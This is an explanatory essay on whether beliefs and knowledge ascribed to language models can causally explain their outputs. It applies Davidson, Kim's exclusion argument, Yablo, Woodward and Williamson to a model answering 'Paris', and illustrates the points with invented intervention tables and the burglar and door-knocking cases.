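# Whether beliefs and knowledge ascribed to AI systems can causally explain what they output

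## What is claimed when an output is explained by a belief

A language model is a computer program that takes in text and produces words that plausibly follow it. When a model receives the prompt "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of" and writes "Paris", people tend to explain the output as they would explain a person's answer, by saying that the model believes or knows that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris. Philosophers have long argued about what such explanations claim when the subject is a human being, and about whether beliefs are really among the causes of what people say and do. The same dispute arises again for language models, except that researchers can record and alter every step of a model's processing.

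A statement that a person or system believes, knows or wants something is a mental-state attribution. Three explanations of the model's one-word output rest on such attributions:

- It wrote "Paris" because it believes that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris.
- It wrote "Paris" because it believes this truly.
- It wrote "Paris" because it knows this.

The three explanations get stronger down the list. Knowing something requires believing it truly, which requires believing it, so a person who offers the knowledge explanation has the most to defend. If the speaker means "because" literally, each explanation commits her to claiming that the model is in the ascribed state and that the state helped cause the output.

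### Belief, true belief and knowledge

Philosophers use "belief" for the attitude of taking something to be the case, without implying faith or hesitation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Belief* (2006) gives the ordinary example of believing that a coffee mug is on the desk. According to functionalism, a common view, a belief differs from a hope or a guess in the role it plays. The entry on belief in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science divides this role into what typically produces the state (evidence), how it interacts with other states (the believer reasons from it) and what it leads to (she acts in ways that would satisfy her desires if the belief were true). Someone who believes that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris has probably read or heard that it is, will infer that it is in France, and will travel to Paris if she wants to see it.

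Researchers look for something similar when they change a fact stored in a model to see how far the change spreads. *Long-form evaluation of model editing* (2024) includes an example in its rating guidelines in which the new fact is that the Eiffel Tower is in Rome. A passage that puts the neighbouring Champ de Mars in Rome and then calls it an attraction in Paris gets the lowest mark for consistency.

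Philosophers disagree about what having a belief requires. Representationalists think a believer has a stored internal representation of the fact, which she can recall. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example, Kai reads that garden snails are hermaphrodites, thinks no more about it, and days later tells a daughter during a video about molluscs. The stored belief was plausibly among the causes of the remark. Dispositionalists define belief by the pattern of actual and possible behaviour. In their example, an alien named Rudolfo steps out of a spacecraft and becomes a tax lawyer and a football fan. He seems to believe that a field goal is worth three points, regardless of what is in his head. A measurement of a model's internals could therefore settle whether the model has a belief for a representationalist but not for a dispositionalist.

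In *The Philosophy of Language Models*, Millière and Buckner (2026) find the same range of opinion about models. Some philosophers regard talk of models' beliefs as a category error or a convenient fiction. Others think that models' coherent, goal-directed language is reason enough to take such talk literally. David Chalmers proposes looking for "generalized propositional attitudes", which would help explain what models do without assuming that they have human-like minds. The neutral term "belief-like state" is used here for an internal state that plays some of the roles of belief, whether or not it is belief.

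Knowledge requires true belief, because nobody can know a falsehood. Williamson (2015) points out in *Knowledge and belief* that people who thought the earth was flat did not know that it was flat, though they believed that they knew. But true belief is not enough for knowledge, even with good evidence. *Is Justified True Belief Knowledge?* (Gettier, 1963) gives the standard demonstration. Smith and Jones have applied for a job. The company's president has told Smith that Jones will get it, and Smith has counted ten coins in Jones's pocket, so he concludes that the man who will get the job has ten coins in his pocket. In fact Smith will get the job, and he too happens to have ten coins in his pocket. Smith's conclusion is true and he has strong evidence for it, but he does not know it.

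A mere true belief is a belief that is true but isn't knowledge. A model could have one if it could have beliefs at all. For example, a model's training text might mention the Eiffel Tower only in novels whose authors chose the locations of landmarks at random and happened to choose Paris for the tower. The model would then write "Paris" and be right by luck.

### What makes a belief about the Eiffel Tower

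The content of a belief is how the world has to be for the belief to be true. "Snow is white" and "Schnee ist weiss" express the same content in different words. So if a system believes that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris, this should show in its answers to French prompts as well as English ones, and to questions about which river the tower overlooks. A tendency to produce "Paris" after one English string is not enough to count as that belief.

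The content of a belief may depend on more than what is inside the believer. Williamson imagines a pilot who knows that he is flying above the Atlantic, and an exact duplicate of him on a distant planet, flying above an ocean that the inhabitants there also call "Atlantic". The pilots' heads are identical down to the microscopic details, but each pilot has thoughts only about his own ocean.

Millière and Buckner describe two conditions, on which theories of content have converged, for a state inside a neural network to represent something. The state must reliably carry information about that thing, and the system must use the information in producing its behaviour. These conditions don't explain how a state could misrepresent something. If flies and the occasional bee both trigger a certain state in a frog's brain, one could say that the state represents flies-or-bees and is never wrong.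 The usual solution appeals to the state's function. Evolution selected it for catching flies, so a response to a bee is an error. Training might give a model's states functions in a similar way. Millière and Buckner report an argument that later training on human preferences, which favours accurate answers, can give internal states the function of tracking facts about the world. If no account along these lines works, then on a representationalist view all three explanations of "Paris" fail, because the model has no state with the right content.

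### How a model gets from the prompt to "Paris"

The model first cuts the prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary, and turns each token into a list of numbers. These lists pass through a stack of layers. In every layer, a mechanism called attention updates each token's numbers with a weighted mixture of information from other tokens. By the upper layers, the numbers at the final "of" can reflect that the sentence is about the Eiffel Tower and that a city's name should come next. The numbers that the model computes for a given input are its activations. The weights are the numbers that govern the computation, and they stay fixed from one input to the next. During training, an algorithm repeatedly adjusts the weights so that the model gives more probability to the token that actually came next in a huge body of text. Developers then train a chatbot further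 on sample conversations and on people's rankings of its answers.

At the last position the model computes a score z for every token in the vocabulary. A standard formula converts the scores into probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

T is the temperature, which whoever runs the model can set. The program then either takes the most probable token or draws one at random according to the probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the whole computation again.

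An invented example shows how much the last step, sampling, matters. Only three tokens have any real chance, with scores of 5 for "Paris", 2 for "Rome" and 1 for "light". At a temperature of 1, "Paris" has a probability of about 94% and "Rome" about 5%. At a temperature of 2, "Paris" falls to about 74% and "Rome" rises to about 16%, although the weights and activations are the same. If the output is "Rome", the random draw may be the reason, so the output is poor evidence of any belief about Rome.

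One quick argument that belief had nothing to do with an output is that a developer trained the model to predict tokens, so predicting tokens is all it does. Millière and Buckner call this the redescription fallacy. The training objective shaped the system, but it does not fully describe what the trained system does. The exclusion argument is a more serious worry. It holds that the machinery already determines the output, which leaves no causal role for a belief, and it can also be made against human beliefs. *Deflating Deflationism* (2025) distinguishes the objection that mental explanations are superfluous from the objection that a model has the wrong kind of history for them to apply at all. The objection about history is hard to establish because it depends on proving a negative, for example that models do not represent what a reader has in mind.

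### The fact that needs explaining

The explanandum of an explanation is the fact to be explained, and it is easy to switch from one explanandum to another without noticing. "Actions, Reasons, and Causes" (1963), the first paper in Davidson's *Essays on Actions and Events* (2001), has a good example. A man flips a switch and thereby turns on the light; without realising it, he also alerts a prowler. Davidson counts this as one action under several descriptions. The man's wish to turn on the light explains why he flipped the switch, but it does not give his reason for alerting the prowler, because he had none.

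"The model wrote 'Paris'" and "the model answered correctly" describe the same event but state different facts. Suppose the model was asked where the Eiffel Tower is, and the French government had moved the tower to Lyon the night before. The same prompt would have gone through the same weights and produced "Paris", but the answer would have been wrong. The tower's current location affects whether the answer is correct but not which word the model writes, although its location when the training text was written can affect the word. So a belief, true or false, seems enough to explain the word, while an explanation of why the answer is correct has to involve truth. If the model answers correctly about hundreds of landmarks, luck is no longer a credible explanation, and we need to include whatever connects the model's states to the facts.

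Williamson's example of two quiz contestants illustrates this point, though he uses it to argue that knowledge entails belief. Kerry and Terry each read a history of China years ago and have forgotten doing so. Answers pop into their heads, and both take them for guesses. Kerry's answers are all right, while Terry's are all wrong because his book was full of mistakes. The explanation of why they gave those answers is the same for both, that a book left traces in memory. The quality of the books matters only for explaining why Kerry was right and Terry wasn't. A language model depends on its training text in much the same way.

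A belief can also be cited to explain why a model wrote one thing rather than another. The model's belief that the tower is in Paris might explain why it wrote "Paris" rather than "Rome". It would not explain why it wrote "Paris" rather than "light", since Paris is the city of light and both continuations agree with the belief. Explaining that choice requires looking at how people usually finish such sentences.

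### Prediction, justification and cause

Attributing a belief to a system can help someone predict what it will do, show that what it did was reasonable, or identify what caused it to do that. An attribution can do one of these without doing the others. The Eiffel Tower's location makes "Paris" a good answer, so it can justify the answer however the model arrived at it. In Davidson's example, the fact that you stepped on my toes neither explains nor justifies my stepping on yours unless I believe that you did it. The belief explains my action even if it is false.

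Before 1963, many philosophers doubted that this sort of explanation was causal. *Reasons, actions, and the will* recounts that they were convinced reasons could not cause anything, and that Davidson did most to overturn this consensus. His opponents held that giving someone's reason redescribes the action and places it in an intelligible pattern, as when we say that a driver who raised his arm was signalling a turn. Davidson accepted that reasons do this, but argued that such a redescription leaves out part of the explanation.

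Davidson starts with what he calls a primary reason, which pairs a favourable attitude towards actions of some kind with a belief that this action is of that kind. A person can have such a reason and act in accordance with it, yet not have acted for that reason. Davidson imagines someone who poisons Charles and wants to save him pain, but who also wants him out of the way. Both motives fit the act, so if only one of them moved the poisoner, we cannot tell which from the fit alone. Saying that the poisoner acted because he wanted to spare Charles therefore adds something to saying that he had this motive and that it fits the act. Davidson proposes that the reason which explains the action is the one that caused it.

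The argument, as Davidson presents it, is an inference to the best available account. *Actions, Reasons, and Motivational Strength* objects that, to explain why someone acts on one reason rather than another, a causal theorist must add that some motives are stronger than others, and that an opponent of causal theories can say this too. The objection weakens the case for causes as the only possible answer, but not the observation that having a reason is different from acting on it, which is the part of the argument that matters most for language models. Suppose a model has a belief-like state about where the Eiffel Tower is, and also a shallow habit of writing "Paris" after "city of", learned from how often the phrase occurs. Both favour the same word. If the habit alone produced the output, the belief explanation is false, even though the model has the state and the output fits it.

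In Davidson's account, a belief produces an action only together with an attitude such as a desire, which is easy to forget in the case of a model. A model asked for a comic story in which the Eiffel Tower is in Rome may well write "Rome" with its belief-like state unchanged. Explaining "Paris" by a belief therefore also assumes that the model tends to continue the text truthfully, or something else that has the same effect.

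Two objections that Davidson answers also arise for AI models. The first is that beliefs are standing states, whereas causes are events. Davidson replies that people often name states as causes, as when they say a bridge collapsed because of a structural defect, provided that some event set things off. For a model, that event can be the arrival of the prompt. The second objection is that causes require laws, and nobody has a strict law linking beliefs to actions. Davidson replies that a causal claim requires only that some law covers the two events under some description. If a hurricane reported on page 5 of Tuesday's *Times* causes a catastrophe reported on page 13 of Wednesday's *Tribune*, the law covering them need not mention newspaper pages. A belief might therefore cause an output even though the exact regularities concern only weights and activations.

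Psychologists can test causal claims about people's beliefs. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science describes a design in which researchers give some smokers cigarettes with nicotine and others cigarettes without it, then tell half of each group that their cigarettes contain nicotine and the other half that they don't. This varies belief and nicotine independently. Believing they were getting nicotine affected smokers' craving more than actually getting it did.

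Successful prediction is weaker evidence than that. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) tests whether a single set of beliefs can account for a model's various outputs. Early models did not fit this description especially well, but highly capable ones were coherent enough for it to predict their behaviour well, which makes belief attributions useful to anyone who has to anticipate what a model will do. The paper does not try to settle whether belief also requires a particular kind of internal state, and it grants that a sceptic could accept every result and still deny that the models believe anything.

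A sceptic could reasonably say that predicting a model's output by ascribing beliefs to it doesn't show that those beliefs cause the output. Anyone with an atlas can predict most of what a good model will write about where famous buildings are, even though the atlas has no effect on the model. The predictions succeed because the atlas and the training text describe the same cities. A belief ascription could be useful for prediction in the same way, without identifying a cause of the output.

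## Whether a belief can be a cause when the machinery already fixes the output

If sound, the exclusion argument would rule out beliefs as causes, in people as well as machines. Its best-known advocate is Jaegwon Kim. Raatikainen (2018) observes that a considerable part of the philosophy of mind now centers on Kim's views on mental causation.

### Kim's argument

Kim argues against non-reductive physicalism, the view that mental states depend entirely on physical states but are not identical to them. Many of its supporters start from functionalism. If a state's role is what makes it pain, then a human and an octopus can both be in pain even if their nervous systems have little in common. The physical state that plays this role in a particular creature realises the pain. Since very different physical states could play the role, it seems wrong to identify pain with any one of them.

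The argument has five premises, which can be put together from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mental Causation* and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mind and the Causal Exclusion Problem*:

- Realisation: whenever someone has a belief or desire, some physical state of her brain realises it.
- Distinctness: the belief or desire is not identical to that physical state.
- Completeness: every physical event that has a cause has a sufficient physical cause.
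- Exclusion: an event has only one sufficient cause at any given time, except in cases of overdetermination, as when two bullets hit a man's heart at once and either would have killed him.
- No overdetermination: human actions are not routinely like the man with two bullets in his heart.

Suppose Jennie eats a peach because she wants one. Her eating is a physical event, so some state of her brain is a sufficient cause of it. According to non-reductive physicalism, her desire is not identical to that brain state. If the desire were also a sufficient cause, her eating would have two such causes, and so would everything else she does on purpose. Kim concludes that non-reductive physicalists must deny that the desire caused her to eat. That leaves them with epiphenomenalism, the view that mental states have physical causes but no physical effects.

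Yablo's *The Seven Habits of Highly Effective Thinkers* illustrates the intuition behind Kim's argument with a scene from a Ray Bradbury novel. Twelve-year-old Douglas stands in a cupola at dawn, points at the town and orders it to wake up, and the courthouse clock booms. The clock's machinery had already guaranteed that it would boom, so Douglas's orders contributed nothing. According to Kim's argument, Douglas's decision to point contributed nothing either, because his nerves and muscles had already guaranteed that his finger would move.

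The same problem arises for reasoning, in which one belief is supposed to cause another. If someone believes that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris and infers that it is in France, the brain state that realises her belief about Paris already suffices for the one that realises her belief about France.

### The argument applied to a language model

Nobody can check the completeness of physics neuron by neuron in a human, but anyone with a language model's weights can check something similar by running the program twice. The weights, prompt, temperature and seed (a number that fixes the seemingly random draws in sampling) determine every activation and the output word, apart from tiny rounding differences between machines. A researcher who printed every number computed on the way to "Paris" would find many multiplications and additions, but no step marked as a belief.

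Kim's exclusion premise, however, concerns causes that operate at the same time, so the cause that competes with the belief-like state is the pattern of activations that realises it. The weights and the prompt don't compete with it, because they come earlier and help to produce it. The pattern, together with the weights in the remaining layers and the seed, is enough to produce "Paris". If the belief-like state is something more than the pattern, it is hard to see what it adds.

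Randomness in the output doesn't give the belief a causal role either. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that completeness can be restated so that a physical cause only has to determine an event's probability. If the activations already give "Paris" a probability of 94%, the belief contributes nothing further to that probability.

If this argument rules out a model's beliefs as causes, it should also rule out its activations, even though it seems to support the common remark that a model's output is "just weights and activations". The same model can run on chips of different designs, which store its activations in physically different ways. The activations are therefore multiply realisable too, and by the same reasoning the real causes would be electric charges. The argument would also rule out most causes in biology and geology. Some philosophers take this as a sign that it contains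 a mistake. Others, including Kim, think the main question is how a mental state could cause anything when its realiser already seems to produce the whole effect, and that pointing to geology doesn't answer it.

### Causes with the right amount of detail

Yablo answers that a cause should contain the right amount of detail for its effect. His best-known example is Sophie, a pigeon who has learned to peck only at red targets. She sees a scarlet target and pecks. The target's being scarlet guaranteed the peck, but that does not make its being red irrelevant. Its being red seems the better candidate for the cause, because Sophie would also have pecked at a crimson target.

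Yablo makes this precise by saying that one candidate cause screens off another if the effect would still have occurred had the first occurred without the second. He treats being red as a part of being scarlet, much as driving home is a part of speeding home. A proportional cause screens off anything it is part of, and none of its own parts screens it off. Being red meets both conditions. It screens off being scarlet, since Sophie would still have pecked at another shade of red. Being coloured, which is a part of being red, does not screen off being red, since she would not have pecked at a blue target.

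The test compares a cause only with its own parts and with things it is part of. This restriction matters for a language model because the activations in the next layer are also enough to produce "Paris", and once they are in place, the output doesn't depend on how they arose. Yablo points out that the same is true of any cause that works through intermediate steps. If that were enough to disqualify beliefs, no cause could precede its effect, a conclusion he finds in an argument of Bertrand Russell's.

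In the Eiffel Tower case, the exact activation pattern is too detailed, like scarlet. It consists of thousands of numbers, and rewording the prompt or adding a typo would change many of them, but the model would probably still write "Paris". "The model represents the tower as being in some city" is not detailed enough, because it is also true of a model that is about to write "Rome". "The model represents the tower as being in Paris" may have the right level of detail.

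Whether it is depends on the model. Suppose a researcher gives two models the usual prompt and, in each, sets the activations at the final "of" to five different patterns in turn. The numbers are invented.

| Pattern | Where it represents the tower as being | Chance of "Paris" in model A | Chance of "Paris" in model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Paris | 94% | 94% |
| 2 | Paris | 93% | 31% |
| 3 | Paris | 95% | 88% |
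| 4 | Rome | 3% | 3% |
| 5 | Rome | 2% | 76% |

In model A, content accounts for nearly everything. Once we know that a pattern represents the tower as being in Paris, finding out which pattern it is moves the chance of "Paris" by about one percentage point:

Pr("Paris" | content and exact pattern) ≈ Pr("Paris" | content)

In model B, patterns with the same content lead to different outputs. Content still makes some difference, since the average chance of "Paris" is 71% for the Paris patterns and about 40% for the Rome patterns. But most of the variation comes from something else, so "it wrote 'Paris' because it represents the tower as being in Paris" would be a poor explanation.

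Results like model B's count against a belief explanation only if the circumstances are the same, because a request for a comic story can change the word the model outputs without changing its belief-like state.

Two other results would defeat the explanation. If the model wrote "Paris" for any famous French building, even a castle on the Loire, the proportional cause would be that it represents the tower as French. If the model still wrote "Paris" when its activations represented the tower as being in Rome, because it habitually writes "Paris" after "city of", that habit would be a real rival to the belief, as the clock's machinery is to Douglas. Proportionality rules out a belief's own realiser as a rival, but it doesn't rule out independent causes such as this habit.

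The researcher also needs a way to tell what a pattern represents without looking at the word it leads to. Otherwise "the model represents the tower as being in Paris" might just mean "the model is in a state that makes it write 'Paris'", which would not explain why it wrote that word. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises this as a general problem for functionalism, since it is true but uninformative to say that a state causes the effects that define it. One remedy is to look at other effects, such as the model's answer when someone asks which river is nearby.

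### Is proportionality too strict?

*Crimson brain, red mind* objects that brain states are not related to mental states as scarlet is to red. Different shades of red exclude each other, and a shade of red is not also a shade of something unrelated to colour. But an activation pattern can simultaneously carry the information that the text is in English, that it is about a tower and that a city's name should come next. The objection seems right about shades, but another of Yablo's examples fits better, in which a pigeon pecks at patches that are both red and round. Nobody thinks that a patch's being both red and round makes its redness irrelevant. A pattern that carries several pieces of information is more like this combination than like a shade.

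The claim that only proportional causes are causes is harder to defend. Lawrence Shapiro and Elliott Sober describe a quantity Y that depends on X and is 6 both when X is 3 and when X is 22. If X is 3, it would be strange to deny that this caused Y to be 6 merely because X being 22 would have had the same effect.

James Woodward, a philosopher of science, accepts this in *Proportionality* (2021) and treats proportionality as a matter of degree. A causal claim can include a dependence that doesn't exist, as in "Sophie pecked because the target was coloured", or omit one that does, as in "Sophie pecked because the target was scarlet", which leaves out the other reds. Only the first failing makes a claim false. On this version, the exact activations and the belief-like state can both be causes of "Paris", and in model A the claim about the activations omits more. Peter Menzies and Christian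 List take the more radical position that it is typically the realiser that is excluded as a cause. Woodward's *Intervening in the Exclusion Argument* (2014) defends a different treatment. A defender of belief explanations does not need the radical position, since she only has to show that the belief is not excluded.

How much detail an explanation needs also depends on the effect being explained. The content of the model's state may be enough to explain why it wrote "Paris", but explaining the exact probability of that word requires the exact activation values. In the earlier sampling example, a small change in the activations that raised the score for "Paris" from 5 to 5.1 would raise its probability from 93.6% to 94.2%, a difference that no belief about Paris explains.

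Some philosophers build a reply to Kim on this point. They argue that the physical state explains exactly how someone waves her arm, while her belief explains why the movement counts as hailing a cab, so the two explain different things. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that the exact movement already guarantees that she hails the cab, so there still seem to be two sufficient causes. In the same way, the exact scores and the seed guarantee the word. Defenders answer that this kind of overdetermination is harmless because the causes, unlike the two bullets in the man's heart, are not independent. It is therefore no coincidence that a belief and its realiser both lead to "Paris".

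### Program explanation

Frank Jackson and Philip Pettit concede more to Kim. They hold that only the realising state is causally efficacious, meaning that it produces the behaviour. A mental state can still be causally relevant, in their sense, because its presence ensures that some state capable of producing the behaviour is there. They call an explanation that cites such a mental state a program explanation, by analogy with a computer program, which ensures that certain things happen in a machine although the machine's parts produce them. One of their illustrations is a closed flask that cracks when the water inside it boils. A particular molecule struck the glass hard enough to start the crack, but the temperature made it almost certain that some molecule would.

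On this account, the activation pattern produced "Paris", while the model's representation of the tower as being in Paris ensured that some pattern with that effect was present. Explaining the output by this representation shows that different activations could have produced the same word, which a list of the activations does not show.

Many people who say "because it believes so" mean that the belief helped to produce the answer. Jackson and Pettit offer only a weaker kind of causal relevance, but their standard for producing an effect is demanding. Electric charges realise the activations, so by the same reasoning the activations do not produce "Paris" either. If the weaker relevance is enough for activations to causally explain the answer, it is hard to see why it would not be enough for a belief.

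Another objection is that an output can depend on a property that plays no part in causing it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a soprano who shatters a glass by singing the word "shatter". Her pitch breaks the glass, and the meaning of the word is irrelevant. Suppose God had decided to protect the glass if the word meant anything else. The breaking would then depend on the word's meaning, but the pitch would still be its cause. A sceptic can say that a model's output likewise depends on the content of the model's state without being caused by that content.

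The comparison is not exact, because a soprano can sing a different word at the same pitch, whereas a model with the same activations must also be in whatever state they realise. The comparison is closer if what a state represents depends partly on the model's surroundings or history. That dependence would also allow someone to use the exclusion argument against knowledge.

### Causes as things one could change

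Woodward (2011), in *Interventionism and Causal Exclusion*, responds to Kim with a different account of causation, interventionism. On Woodward's definition, X causes Y in circumstances B if and only if some possible intervention that changes X from one value to another, with variables off the path from X to Y held fixed, would change Y. Franklin-Hall (2016), in *High-Level Explanation and the Interventionist's Variables Problem*, describes an intervention as an ideal or surgical manipulation.

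Let X be the city where the model represents the tower as being, let Y be the next word, and let B include the prompt, the weights and the seed. If some intervention that changed X from Paris to Rome would also change Y, then the model's representation of the tower's location is a cause of the next word. The definition does not require X to have any effect beyond those of its realiser. Baumgartner recounts that Shapiro, Sober, Menzies and others have argued for this reason that interventionism protects non-reductive physicalism from Kim's argument.

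High-level states pass Woodward's test, but so do fine-grained physical ones, and Franklin-Hall argues that nothing in his account explains why we should prefer the high-level explanation. In later work, Woodward says that proportionality permits high-level explanations without requiring them, and adds that in practice we never know the exact physical state. This practical defence is weaker for language models, where researchers can know every activation. But they may still not know which differences among the activations matter to the output. If an explanation that cites content is true, they can learn from it that differences between patterns with the same content don't matter much.

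### Changing a belief without changing its basis

Holding other factors fixed is essential to the interventionist method. *Mental causation by causal modelling* discusses a case in which Apprentice shoots Victim dead, and Expert would have fired if Apprentice had not. Victim would have died either way, so to see that Apprentice's shot made a difference, we have to hold fixed the fact that Expert did not fire.

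Baumgartner uses this requirement to argue against mental causes. The activation pattern is a cause of "Paris", and it does not lie on a path from the belief-like state to the word. An intervention on the belief-like state should therefore hold the pattern fixed. But nobody can make a model represent the tower as being in Rome without changing some of its activations. So no proper intervention on the state is possible, and by Woodward's definition the state causes nothing. In practice, researchers can change a model's internal representation only by changing numbers, so a sceptic can always attribute the result to the numbers instead.

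Woodward replies that exclusion arguments are mistaken about what to hold fixed. When we test the effect of Apprentice's shot, we hold Expert's gun fixed because Expert could fire whatever Apprentice does, which would mislead us about that effect. But a state cannot change while its realiser stays the same. Similarly, an airline testing whether an aircraft's total load affects how much fuel it burns cannot vary the total while holding the weight of every bag and passenger fixed, and it would be wrong to conclude from this that total load makes no difference. An intervention on a belief is therefore allowed to change the belief's realiser too.

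This seems right, but it has not ended the dispute. *Anti-reductionist Interventionism* (2023) describes a challenge based on causal Bayesian networks, the diagrams of variables and arrows that interventionists use to connect causes with probabilities. Once we know the exact activation pattern, learning what it represents cannot change the probability of the output "Paris". The pattern therefore screens off the content, which appears to have no influence of its own.

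Yablo's definition gives a different result, because he asks what would happen if the pattern occurred without the content, and that is impossible. The probabilistic fact also does not show that the content plays no part, because the complete list of activations screens off every summary of them, useful or worthless. In model A, the content very nearly screens off the exact pattern as well. This is a substantial fact about the model, and it would not be true of a worthless summary.

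Woodward's reply allows an intervention on a belief to change the realiser, so it requires that the effect not depend much on which new realiser the intervention produces. That requirement might not be met. In model B, making the model represent the tower as being in Rome leaves the chance of "Paris" at 3% with one pattern and 76% with the other, so there is no definite answer to what the change in content would do. Rellihan argues that this requirement creates a problem for functionalists within Woodward's own framework, because different realisers of a functional state may differ in their effects.

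Kim can accept that the results for model A show that the word depends on the belief-like state, and still reject Woodward's interpretation. In his view, the results don't explain how that state could produce anything if it is distinct from the activations. One solution, which Kim has proposed, is to deny that the two are distinct. There may be no single state of pain that people and octopuses share, only pain-in-humans and pain-in-octopuses, each identical to a physical state. In the same way, believing that the tower is in Paris might, in a particular model, be identical to having activations of a certain kind. The belief would then cause "Paris" because the activations do. But two models with different internal workings would not share a belief in the full sense, and "because it believes that the tower is in Paris" would name a different cause in each.

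### What is left to experiment

Kim's identity proposal and Woodward's account both allow a belief to cause an output even when the machinery that produces the output is completely known. Neither gives any reason to think that a particular model has such a belief.

To find out, researchers would have to make several different changes to the model's representation of where the tower is, and check whether the word changes each time as expected from the new content. They would also have to vary the activations while keeping the content the same, and check whether the word stays the same. If a model behaved like model B, they would have reason to reject the belief explanation for that model, even if people's beliefs cause their actions. These tests assume that the belief-like state is something inside the model. A dispositionalist, who thinks belief is a pattern in behaviour, would instead look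 at the model's answers to many prompts.

Such experiments would not settle the disagreement between Kim and Woodward, who could agree in advance about every result. They disagree about whether it is enough that changing the cause would change the effect, or whether the cause must also produce the effect in some further sense. Anyone who applies this further requirement to a model's beliefs should also apply it to its activations.

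## Whether knowledge predicts action better than true belief

The standard view in the philosophy of action explains what people do by their beliefs and desires. It treats knowledge as dispensable because beliefs seem to be enough to cause actions. For example, a woman who takes an umbrella because she knows it is raining would also have taken it if she had only believed it was. In *Knowledge and Its Limits* (2000), Timothy Williamson argues that knowledge explains some actions better than belief does, especially actions that someone has to keep up for a while.

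### The burglar and the visitor

Williamson's best-known case concerns a burglar who spends all night ransacking a house, although staying so long increases his risk of being caught. Williamson's explanation is that the burglar knew when he went in that there was a diamond in the house. *Persistent burglars and knocks on doors* (Logins, 2021) quotes and defends the case.

Saying only that he had a true belief that there was a diamond in the house would be a worse explanation. That belief might have rested on a false one, for example if someone had told him that there was a diamond under the bed when the only diamond was in a drawer. He would then probably have given up and gone home after looking under the bed. If he knew that there was a diamond in the house, his belief did not depend on a false premise like this, and he would probably have kept looking after finding one hiding place empty.

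In the other case, a man is about to knock loudly on your door, and you wonder whether he will take offence if you don't answer. If he knows that you are in, your silence is unlikely to change his mind, and he will probably be offended. If he has a true belief that you are in but doesn't know it, he is more likely to decide that you are out. If he doesn't believe that you are in, he is even less likely to take offence.

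Both cases suggest the same test. Replace "knows" with "believes truly" in the explanation and see whether the action becomes less probable. Williamson claims that, given suitable background conditions, it does:

Pr(searches all night | knows) > Pr(searches all night | believes truly without knowing)

He does not claim this for every action, and he does not want to stop explaining actions by beliefs. The cases also depend on time passing between the state and what it explains, during which a belief can be lost. When a language model answers in one word, there is little time for that to happen.

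### A predictor can also miss cases

Knowledge can pass this test and still be a worse predictor than true belief. Suppose that 100 burglars enter 100 houses. Forty of them know that there is a diamond inside, 20 have a true belief that there is one but don't know it, and 40 have neither the knowledge nor the true belief. Of those who know, 90% search all night, compared with 10% of those who have neither. Whether knowledge or true belief is the better predictor then depends on how many of the 20 with only a true belief search all night.

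The correlation between two yes-or-no facts, A and X, measures how closely they go together. It is 1 if they always do and 0 if they are unrelated:

r = [Pr(A and X) − Pr(A) × Pr(X)] / √[Pr(A) × (1 − Pr(A)) × Pr(X) × (1 − Pr(X))]

If 20% of the mere true believers search all night, then 44 of the 100 burglars do so, and 36 of those 44 know about the diamond. The correlation between searching and knowing is (0.36 − 0.44 × 0.40) / 0.243, or about 0.76. Sixty burglars, including those who know, have a true belief, and 40 of these 60 search all night. The correlation between searching and having a true belief is therefore (0.40 − 0.44 × 0.60) / 0.243, or about 0.56. Both correlations change if more of the mere true believers search all night.

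| Mere true believers who search all night | Correlation of searching with knowing | Correlation of searching with believing truly |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.76 | 0.56 |
| 50% | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| 60% | 0.62 | 0.69 |
| 80% | 0.56 | 0.76 |

In every row, a burglar who knows is more likely to search all night than one who has only a true belief. But in the last two rows, true belief is the better predictor. In the 60% row, 52 burglars search all night, and an explanation citing knowledge leaves out the 12 of them who have only a true belief. Woodward makes the same criticism of explaining Sophie's peck by saying that the target is scarlet. Bernard Molyneux makes a related objection to Williamson, that explanations citing knowledge are not general enough.

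Williamson's own condition for the correlation to favour knowledge, which Magnus and Cohen (2003) quote in a note to *Williamson on knowledge and psychological explanation*, takes account of this. The gap in likelihood of acting between knowers and mere true believers must be much larger than the gap between mere true believers and everyone else. In the first row of the table, these gaps are 70 and 10 percentage points, and in the last row they are 10 and 70.

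No one has measured whether burglars who know there is a diamond in a house search longer than those who only truly believe it, and the answer would depend on why the true beliefs fell short of knowledge. A burglar who was falsely told that the diamond was under the bed gives up early. A burglar whose informant guessed, and said only that it was somewhere in the house, could easily search until dawn. Williamson needs only a significant range of cases like the first, and there plausibly are some. They show that "knows" sometimes predicts action better than "believes truly", but leave open whether some other condition would predict it as well as knowledge does.

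### Williamson's recipe against substitutes

A critic might suggest, for example, that the burglar kept searching because he had a true belief that did not rest on any false premise. Williamson concedes that he can't rule out every such substitute for knowledge one by one, since there are infinitely many. Instead he offers a general method. If a proposed substitute is not equivalent to knowledge, someone could have one without the other, and the method is to construct a case of this kind in which the difference affects what the person does.

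A burglar's true belief might meet the critic's condition of resting on no false premise and still fall short of knowledge because he could easily find misleading evidence, such as a receipt on the desk for a sale of the diamond that later fell through. When he finds the receipt, he leaves. The critic could add that the burglar must keep his belief whatever evidence turns up. But this condition is too strong, because people know many things without being stubborn about them, and a burglar who knows but is not stubborn may behave differently from one who is. Williamson expects the search for a substitute for knowledge to repeat the history of attempts to define it, which shows no sign of success.

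McGlynn (2008), in *Does Knowing Figure Ineliminably in Causal Explanations?*, objects that the recipe assumes what it is meant to prove. Two conditions can be non-equivalent without this ever affecting what anyone does, and Williamson's opponent has no reason to grant that non-equivalence always affects action.

McGlynn's counterexample uses Williamson's own view that knowledge has to be safe, meaning that the belief could not easily have been false. To fill in the details, suppose the diamond's owner tossed a coin that morning to decide whether to move it to a bank, and the result was to leave it in the house. The burglar doesn't know about the toss but has good evidence, with no false premises, that the diamond is in the house. His belief is true but could easily have been false, so if knowledge has to be safe, he doesn't know. Yet he will find exactly what a burglar who knows would find,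 and there seems to be no reason for him to leave any earlier.

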